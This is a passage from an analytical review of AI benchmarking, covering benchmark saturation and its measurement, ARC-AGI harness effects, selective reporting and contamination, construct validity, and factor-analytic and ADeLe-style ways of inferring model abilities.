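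Some concentration is useful because researchers can only compare systems tested on the same benchmark. Borrowing a dataset can also be harmless. For example, a program that generates pictures needs real ones for comparison, and it matters little why someone first collected them. Koch and colleagues also could not distinguish datasets that researchers had adapted, such as by adding new labels, from those they had reused unchanged. The greater risk is that methods become specialised to the quirks of one dataset and the scores exaggerate progress on the task.

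Evidence from after 2021 mostly concerns single fields. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) found that 79 new arXiv papers reported results on one benchmark, LIBERO, in March 2026. Because this is a count and not a share, it cannot show whether concentration rose. The study also shows that automatic matching can overstate a benchmark's use. Of the 1,053 candidate papers its search found, only 551 reported results on LIBERO.

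In graph learning, researchers have been slow to give up flawed datasets. Ritzert found that use of one old collection had declined, but 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers in his comparison still used at least one dataset from a second collection, which includes Texas, Cornell and Squirrel. These datasets are small, and some test data leaked into the training data. Some also barely test graph learning. In 57.3% of papers with results on Cornell, a network of linked web pages, every graph method did worse than the best known result from a multilayer perceptron, which ignores the links. This comparison is slightly harsh, since some of the perceptron results may be newer than the papers.

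Ritzert also found that 67.1% of the papers he analysed listed at least one method with a significantly lower score than another paper had already published for it. Such outdated scores make a new method look better by comparison. He did not correct for the many comparisons he made, so chance explains some of these cases, and two papers may use the same name for slightly different methods. But the problem was less common on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, which suggests losing Papers with Code could make it worse.

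### Broad tests and the old hierarchy

Most of these datasets predate the shift to general models, whose developers now rely heavily on broader tests. SWE-bench, for example, measures whether a system can repair a software project's code, given a real problem report. Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic subjects.

SWE-bench can still be written as a triple of software repair, the chosen set of problems, and the percentage resolved, but the triple no longer makes clear what is being compared. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard as a "configuration or method", which can combine a language model with software for searching files and running programs. Two entries may use the same model and get different scores, so Rogge's site has separate reports on the surrounding software, or harness, used in tests of coding agents.

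It is less clear where such a test belongs in the hierarchy. Repairing a program involves reading English, finding the fault among many files, writing code and checking that it works. ITO could give the test several parents, as it does for image question answering. But placing it under most of the 16 top-level classes would tell readers little about the test, and any rise in its score would count as progress in each of those classes. A separate class for general tests would avoid this double counting, but it would group very different tests, such as a science exam and a software test.

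Blagec and colleagues planned to split ITO's hierarchy into several complementary ones, which would probably work better. One could describe the input, another the subject, and a third what the system has to do, much like the facets Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used for AI as a whole.

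## Record scores and benchmark saturation

A state-of-the-art (SOTA) trajectory is the sequence of record results on one benchmark over time. For example, if successive scores on a translation benchmark were 62%, 71%, 68% and 83%, the trajectory would be 62%, 71%, 83%. The 68% is left out because it did not beat the earlier 71%.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) distinguishes three possible explanations for a flat stretch in such a curve. Methods may have stopped improving (technological stagnation), researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark (stagnation of research intensity), or scores may have reached the highest level the test allows (saturation).

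If forty teams have tried for two years to beat a record of 60% and failed, the problem is probably hard for current methods. If nobody has tried, the unchanged record provides almost no information about AI. In either case, the benchmark is saturated only if something about the test makes scores above 60% impossible. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs the results below the record and some idea of the highest possible score.

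### 3,765 benchmarks up to 2022

Ott and colleagues used data from Papers with Code on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks, which covered 947 tasks. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. To compare the shapes of the curves, the researchers kept trajectories with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 654 benchmarks, some with several metrics, and 1,079 trajectories. A self-organising map, a neural network that groups similar items, sorted them into three clusters:

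| Shape | Trajectories | Share | A benchmark with this shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet (recognising objects in photographs) |
| Saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising actions in videos) |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

The second cluster mixes two of the explanations above because it contains every curve that soon came close to the best result ever reported on its benchmark. A record stuck at 40% can therefore have the same shape as one stuck at 99%. The table also covers only 17% of the benchmarks, so it does not show that a third of all benchmarks saturate.

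The researchers mapped the life cycle of benchmarks by classifying each one, for each year, as new, established with a new record, established without one, or disbanded, meaning that no later results exist. In language research, the number of new benchmarks grew quickly from 2015 to 2018. From 2019, many existing benchmarks had no new records, and fewer new ones appeared in 2020, mostly for inference and reasoning. In vision, the first wave of new benchmarks came around 2013 for image classification, which still had new records in 2021. The number of disbanded benchmarks was highest in 2021, but the data ended soon afterwards, so some of these may have had new results later.

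Among datasets with their first results in 2018, the most popular 22% in language and 21% in vision appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. The median popular dataset served two types of task, while the median unpopular one served one. They recommend versatile benchmarks partly because of this difference. However, versatility may be partly a result of popularity, because a dataset with more users is more likely to be tried on a second task.

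The researchers also checked how complete the Papers with Code data were. They took 20 datasets, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a random sample of 365. Fourteen of these reported new records, which implies about 291 in the whole collection. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, roughly a third of that estimate. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could easily be from a fifth to a half.

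Missing results can change the shape of a curve. If a record rises steadily through 60, 64, 68, 72 and 76, but contributors enter only the first result and the last two, the curve shows a long pause and then a burst. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is unpredictable and prone to bursts. This is probably true to some extent, but missing data may account for some of the bursts.

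### How large is a gain?

A gain of five points means different things on different benchmarks. To put gains on a common scale, Ott and colleagues divide each one by the total improvement so far:

r = (current record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

Take a benchmark with records of 50, 55, 60 and 70. The total improvement is 20 points, so the three gains have relative improvements of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Now suppose a new system scores 90. The total improvement becomes 40 points, and all the earlier values change:

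| Gain | r before the new record | r after the new record |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 55 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 55 to 60 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 60 to 70 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 70 to 90 | – | 0.5 |

The gain from 60 to 70 once looked like half of all progress and now looks like a quarter, although the gain itself has not changed. Relative improvement therefore describes a gain's share of the progress on one benchmark up to a given date, and is a poor measure of how important the gain was.

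A benchmark's relative improvements always add up to 1, so one that went from 50% to 52% has the same total as one that went from 50% to 95%. When a benchmark has few records, each record tends to have a large value. Ott and colleagues noticed a slight cluster of large relative improvements in language research around 2018 and 2019, and suggest that language systems may have advanced quickly while benchmarks still had room for higher scores. But many language benchmarks were new in those years, and new benchmarks tend to have few records, which would produce large values even without a real acceleration.

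### Floors and ceilings

A better scale starts from what a useless system would score and ends at what a perfect one would score:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a test offers two equally common answers to every question, the floor is 50%, the score from guessing. A score of 75% is then (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5, or halfway from chance to perfect. A student who knows half of the answers and guesses the rest would get the same score, because half of the guesses would be right. With four options, 75% would be two-thirds of the way. The floor can be higher if one answer is more common than the others, as with the program that labelled every scan healthy and was 95% accurate.

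The ceiling may be below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models and found 63 wrong answer keys. If all the other keys are right, a system that always answered correctly would score 98.8%. The ceiling could be lower, since the study concentrated on disputed questions. A score above the ceiling suggests that a system has learned the wrong answers.

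Systems can exceed human performance and still differ from one another, so human performance isn't a ceiling. Ott and colleagues also cite research on language systems that scored above humans by picking up accidental patterns in the test data that didn't help them with other data. For most of the 3,765 benchmarks, nobody has carefully established a floor or ceiling, so the researchers settled for relative improvement.

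### How quickly benchmarks saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It defines a benchmark as saturated if the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

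R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, which is how much the difference would typically vary by chance. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. If these figures are right, many benchmarks become much less useful within two years. However, the study compared benchmarks of different ages at one time and did not follow each from its release. It also included only benchmarks in current use, so it probably left out old ones that people had abandoned because they were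 saturated.

I have more doubts about the total of 29, because it depends heavily on how the researchers calculate SE. The test sets range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands. To stop the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. Consider a test with 1,600 questions on which the best system scores 92% and the fifth best 89%:

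| Number of questions used in the formula | SE | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (the square root) | 6.5 points | 0.46 | 0.81 | High |
| 1,600 (the actual number) | 1.0 point | 2.9 | 0.0002 | Very low |

Akhtar and colleagues report a check of this kind. When they used the actual numbers, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The index also has no term for the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five systems all score about 30% would count as highly saturated, although the researchers define this as stagnation.

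Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, but it is also a real advantage, since a longer test can detect smaller differences.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

In February 2026, Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated. Record scores on its two newest versions have since risen very fast.

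In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, holds a yearly contest with a private set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

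Contestants achieve such scores with modest resources. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran an openly available language model on four graphics processors for twelve hours, without internet access. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another component revised their answers. The entry scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard.

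ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a system has to work out the goal and the controls by trial. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that leading models scored below 1%, while people could solve all of the games. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness used.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. In the standard one, the model can keep notes that it writes for itself as it plays. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran the model with different amounts of reasoning:

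| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap between scores at the same level ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 at medium. Higher-effort runs cost less in the standard harness because the model needed fewer moves to finish a game.

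OpenAI had already argued for adapted harnesses in July, when it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. It seems reasonable to count this as evidence of capability, since a model that forgets most of its earlier thinking is at an artificial disadvantage. The argument for the standard harness is that it treats all models alike, so differences in scores are more likely to come from the models.

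Either harness can support a fair comparison, but a trend that switches between them is misleading. In November 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Comparing September's 62.7% with November's 100% would suggest a gain of 37 points in two months, but the gain with the standard harness was 7.6 points. There was almost nothing left to gain with the adapted harness, so ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for this developer's models in that setup but still useful with the standard harness.

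### From higher scores to greater capability

People often treat a rising record as proof that AI has become more capable. The inference needs at least three premises:

1. The old and new scores are comparable, and selection or luck does not explain the increase.
2. Systems earned their points by solving the problems, rather than by recalling answers or exploiting faults in the test.
3. Success on these problems depends on the capability in question.

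If all three premises hold, the best systems have more of that capability than before. Each premise has well-known critics. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from the previous ten years and finds problems including gaming, contaminated data and poor construct validity.

Selective reporting can make record scores misleading. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by users' blind votes. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

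If each score contains some random error, the highest of several scores will be too high on average. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap, but a company could have published only the higher score. By my rough calculation, with errors of that size, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high.

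Real versions differ, so choosing the best may also find a better model. The size of the effect is uncertain too. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical models is convincing regardless. Selection exaggerates a trend if it has increased over time. If companies had always published the best of 27 versions, every record would be too high by a similar amount and the rise would be about right.

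Having outsiders run the tests, as is often proposed, makes it harder to report only favorable results, but scores still depend on the tester's choices. Epoch AI runs a number of benchmarks itself and publishes its test definitions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI comparison in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. A new record two points above the old one may therefore not reflect any improvement if different people ran the tests.

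If a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out, and its score may overstate its ability. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. New benchmarks can also be contaminated if they reuse older data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from existing ones.

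Private test sets are the most direct remedy for memorisation. The ARC Prize tested contestants on hidden puzzles, so memorised answers are very unlikely to explain the rise in scores from 24% to 91%. Contestants could still have practised on similar puzzles, and Singh and colleagues found that such practice can raise scores a great deal. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar data rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

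Akhtar and colleagues conclude that private test sets do not prevent saturation, but the evidence is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. The finding also does not show that private sets fail to protect against memorisation, since a private test can saturate because systems have become good at it.

Another remedy is to keep writing new questions, but these work only until they too become public, and writing them is getting more expensive. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* expects the cost of benchmarks to keep rising as AI masters harder tasks, but thinks people will pay because the results will also matter more.

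Faulty questions are a different problem, and they can understate progress. A wrong answer key marks correct answers wrong, so it tends to hide improvement near the maximum score. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified rejects some working solutions. They also cite its finding that scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect whether models were trained on the relevant software projects, which would exaggerate progress.

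Audits can find many of these faults. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that looks for unusual patterns in models' answers. One such pattern would be a question that strong models miss more often than weak ones. On nine popular benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged for expert review were faulty. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched an auditing initiative called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026) describes it in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It labels benchmarks "verified", "flawed" or "not enough info". Without the last label, readers might take the absence of known faults as a sign of quality.

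The third premise is the hardest to defend. It concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its authors say it measures. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts assess the 445 benchmarks, which came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid.

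One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it would do with larger ones. However, when two experts assessed the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately, and many of the 445 benchmarks are probably little used. The results do not show that the few benchmarks in most product announcements are equally weak.

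One reply is to compare several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions from the social sciences. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If both conditions hold, a quirk of any single test is less likely to explain the results.

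The ARC-AGI-3 results leave much room for disagreement, even though the first two premises look fairly secure. ARC Prize designed the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls such success impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Agreement between benchmarks would not settle the disagreement, because most benchmarks have the same limitation. Fewer than 10% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

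## Capabilities as abilities behind many tasks

People who read a benchmark score usually want to know how the system would do on other problems. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a particular job, from ability-oriented evaluation, which measures what it can do or learn to do, including on problems it has never faced.

Hernández-Orallo recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. A Mars rover and a driverless car may share some navigation techniques, but each has one job, so it makes sense to test it on that job. A language model has no fixed list of jobs, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that nobody can test one on every task people may use it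 for. Even a familiar task may be harder in practice than in the benchmark.

### One program per building

The case of the hundred navigation programs, each written for one building, is a good test of the distinction. No single program can navigate in general, but perhaps the set can. Consider these invented results:

| System | Success in the 100 known buildings | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|---|
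| One of the programs | 1% | 0% |
| All 100, with software that picks the right one | 100% | 0% |
| One program that maps a building as it moves | 90% | 88% |

The mapping program does worse than the full set in the known buildings, but it is the only system here with anything like a general ability to navigate. When a new building opens, engineers have to write another program for the set, so the general ability is theirs. If the software explored the building and wrote that program itself, the system would have the general ability, because a system's capabilities include what it can learn to do.

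The line is less clear than the table suggests. With 100,000 programs, almost any new building might resemble an old one closely enough for some program to work. It would then be hard to deny that the set had some navigation skill, however clumsy its design. A large neural network may also contain many specialised routines. It seems best to judge an ability by success on new cases and to treat it as a matter of degree. The range of new cases matters too, since the mapping program might fail in a forest.

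### Finding abilities in patterns of scores

One way to infer abilities is to look for groups of tests on which the same models do well. Take five invented models and four tests:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Reading | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 79 | 81 | 78 |
| B | 78 | 81 | 40 | 42 |
| C | 42 | 41 | 80 | 82 |
| D | 40 | 39 | 39 | 38 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Models that are good at algebra are also good at geometry (the correlation is above 0.99), and the same is true of reading and summarising. But algebra scores barely predict reading scores (the correlation is below 0.1). Two underlying abilities, which we might call mathematics and language, would explain nearly all the variation in the table.

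Factor analysis looks for such quantities, or factors, in larger and messier data. It assumes that

x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of test scores and f is its list of factor scores. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor influences each test, and e is whatever is specific to a test, including errors. Analysts usually express scores in standard deviations from the average. Suppose algebra has a loading of 0.9 on mathematics and 0.1 on language. A model that is one standard deviation above average in mathematics and two below in language should then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 standard deviations above average in algebra.

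A program estimates the loadings, and the analyst then names each factor based on which tests load most heavily on it. Principal component analysis is similar, but it has no separate term for what is specific to a test.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were the first to apply factor analysis to language models. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. These factors fit the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, as the researchers expected with so few models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tried to group tests into categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that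 influenced every test, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were more interested in prediction. They used principal components, and could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents from their scores on simpler tests. The largest of these analyses is Ryan Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which also summarises the other three:

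| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | 33% of the variance that tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tests, mostly MMLU subjects | 65.6% of all variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | About 80% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of the variance that tests share |

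The percentages are not directly comparable, but one factor dominated in each of the three larger samples. The last sample is less impressive than it looks because many of its models are probably closely related. The leaderboard it came from covers only 64 distinct architectures.

Kearns suspects that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. Controlling for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then proposes a new method that lets size influence the abilities. With this method, two factors of similar importance replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

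Size was probably not the reason for this split. The new method also replaces the straight-line relation between abilities and scores with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the curve without any information about size, the result was almost the same (41% and 37%). An analysis can therefore find one large ability or two depending on a technical choice.

### Rating what each item demands

Another way to infer abilities starts from the test items. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) presented ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") in the preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe rates how much of each ability an item requires, then finds the level at which a model starts to fail.

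ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual an item is (atypicality) and how long it would take a competent person (volume). Ten simple additions take longer than one and offer more chances for error, but they require no more mathematical ability, so only the volume is higher. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

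Each scale runs from 0, for items that don't need the ability at all, to "5+". A rubric describes each level and gives three example items for it. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 made little difference to the later predictions.

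To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers take the items where no other demand is higher. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to these rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 and an average accuracy of 62% on these items. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 item, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

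One of the paper's example items is a logic puzzle. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about As and Es? (Nothing does, since all the As could be Es, or none of them.) The puzzle might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. Suppose that it also needs some critical thinking and verbal comprehension, and that a model has these abilities:

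| Demand | Level of the item (d) | Ability of the model (a) | Chance of meeting the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Critical thinking | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 4.5 | 92% |

The last column comes from a simple formula in the supplement to the *Nature* version:

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

The formula gives 50% when ability equals demand. One way to combine the chances is to take their geometric mean, which is about 57% here. If the model's logical ability rose from 3 to 5, the prediction would rise to 79%, but better verbal comprehension would hardly raise it.

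The full calculation averages over all 18 demands and a term for guessing, which can hide a serious weakness. If a model had a 5% chance of meeting one demand and a 95% chance of meeting each of the other 17, the geometric mean of the 18 would still be 81%. Zhou and colleagues got better predictions by training a separate program for each model to learn from its past results how demand levels relate to success. They compared it with two programs that work directly from the text of an item. The table gives the average AUC for telling successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

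| Items to predict | From demand levels | From a fine-tuned language model | From word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels are most useful on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is hardest. Once the items had ratings, training with these levels took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned language model.

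Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably the AUC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for the two models on familiar tasks, rather than the share of correct predictions.

Much of the predictive power doesn't come from the ability scales, although the full set of scales clearly predicts better. Atypicality, volume and guessability alone gave an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, and a single rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 gave 0.73.

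The ratings can also help check what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team (2026) compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with the abilities their items tested over a useful range of levels. For nine of the benchmarks, the two sets of abilities did not overlap. One of the nine was a civil service exam that was supposed to test logical reasoning but also made considerable demands on several other abilities. The standard is strict, because a benchmark whose items all require the right ability can still fail if they require about the same amount of it.

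### The OECD indicators

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators also start from a fixed list of abilities. The introductory report (OECD, 2025) describes nine domains. Three concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six are language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking); and knowledge, learning and memory.

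Each domain has five levels, which lead towards full human equivalence. The indicators took five years to develop, and the OECD released them as a beta version. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report, and another 25 reviewed them.

The OECD has experts assign AI systems to levels, whereas ADeLe calculates abilities from test results. Using expert judgement makes the OECD's ratings harder to reproduce, but it lets them cover robotics and vision, which the first version of ADeLe leaves out because it handles only text. Some reliance on judgement is also unavoidable for now because, as the OECD acknowledges, there are often no adequate benchmarks for the advanced levels.

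An OECD level describes what systems can do "accurately and consistently", while an ADeLe ability is the difficulty level at which a model fails half the time. A model that solved half of all level-4 logic puzzles would have an ADeLe ability of 4, but its performance on them would not be consistent.

The framework has changed somewhat since its release. Bortolaso's (2025) summary of the *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* lists ten indicators, including one for consciousness. A later OECD measure uses the original nine domains to compare what AI can do with what occupations require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, a small gap means an occupation is more exposed to current AI. The OECD does not present the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and how widely employers adopt AI.

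### Doubts about inferred abilities

Factors depend on which models are in the sample. If we remove the specialists B and C from the small table of five models, scores on all four tests rise and fall together. Factor analysis would then find a single general ability, even though the other three models have not changed.

The ADeLe Team generalizes this objection, arguing that an ability that nearly all models of a generation have, or nearly all lack, cannot explain the differences between them and so won't appear as a factor. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The team notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić and Gignac found one, while Epoch AI found two components in a set of mostly mathematics and reasoning tests. Human populations change much more slowly than AI models, and psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests.

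One reply is that a dominant factor has appeared repeatedly, in samples ranging from 77 models to 4,395. The ADeLe researchers respond by estimating each model's abilities from its results alone, so adding other models doesn't change the estimates. This is an advantage, especially for tracking progress over several years. But the estimates still depend on the items and on how the researchers fit the curves. To fit a curve, they assume that every model would fail completely at level 20, and they give this assumption half the total weight. The assumption probably matters most for the strongest models, some of which have estimated abilities above 5, where there are few items.

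It is also doubtful whether categories from human psychology fit machines. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that working memory and processing speed, for example, are useful for describing people but not very informative about AI systems. ADeLe's list builds on work by Tolan and colleagues that linked AI benchmarks to human abilities, and also draws on research on animals and AI. Even so, a model might solve an item without using the ability a person would need, for instance by recalling the answer. The atypicality scale partly addresses this, since a model is less likely to have seen an unusual item before.

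The main defence of the categories is that they predict success. Two other classifications, including Bloom's levels of educational goals, predicted it less well, with AUCs of only 0.66 on familiar tasks. This is good evidence that the ADeLe scales are useful, but weaker evidence that they correspond to separate abilities inside the models. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of categories is not that important, as long as researchers check how well they predict results. The most useful scales also vary by model family. Logical reasoning ranked second for Meta's models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's.

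A third objection is that training could make scores correlated even if no single ability lay behind them. Developers train a model on many kinds of problem at once, and those with more money and data can improve it on all of them, much as good tutors in every subject may raise a pupil's marks in all of them. Ilić and Gignac raise this possibility in their paper's subtitle, where they ask whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or "achievement".

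Model size is one such common cause, but it doesn't account for everything, since Kearns still found a moderate correlation after adjusting for it. Training can also produce real general abilities, just as physical exercise can make someone better at several sports. The best test of whether an improvement is general is whether it carries over to problems the model wasn't trained on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Chatbot Arena data, for example, it improved a great deal on similar questions but little elsewhere. Ruan and colleagues' successful predictions for agents are somewhat encouraging, but the same developers may have trained their models well for both the simple tests and the agent tasks.

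### Uneven profiles

The ADeLe profiles of 15 models show that newer models are generally stronger, but not in every ability. How much a model knew depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were clearly better at logic and mathematics. More surprisingly, they were also better at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although the result for understanding other minds rests on only about 300 items. These gains appeared even in a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from a larger model's output. The small models still knew much less than the large ones, and some did poorly at spatial reasoning.

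Performance can also vary greatly within one domain. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on easier reasoning tests and below 15% on harder ones. Some of the disagreement about whether language models can reason is therefore about which tests to use.

*Recent progress on the science of evaluations* mentions systems that can handle advanced mathematics but struggle with long games such as Pokémon. The ADeLe Team considers such "jaggedness" inconsistent with the idea that language models have only one to three underlying abilities. The two can be compatible, because factor analysis explains differences between models, while jaggedness is unevenness among one model's abilities. Suppose every model scores 40 points lower on a long game than on mathematics. Every model would be equally uneven, but one factor could still explain all the differences between models, since the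 best at mathematics would also be the best at the game.

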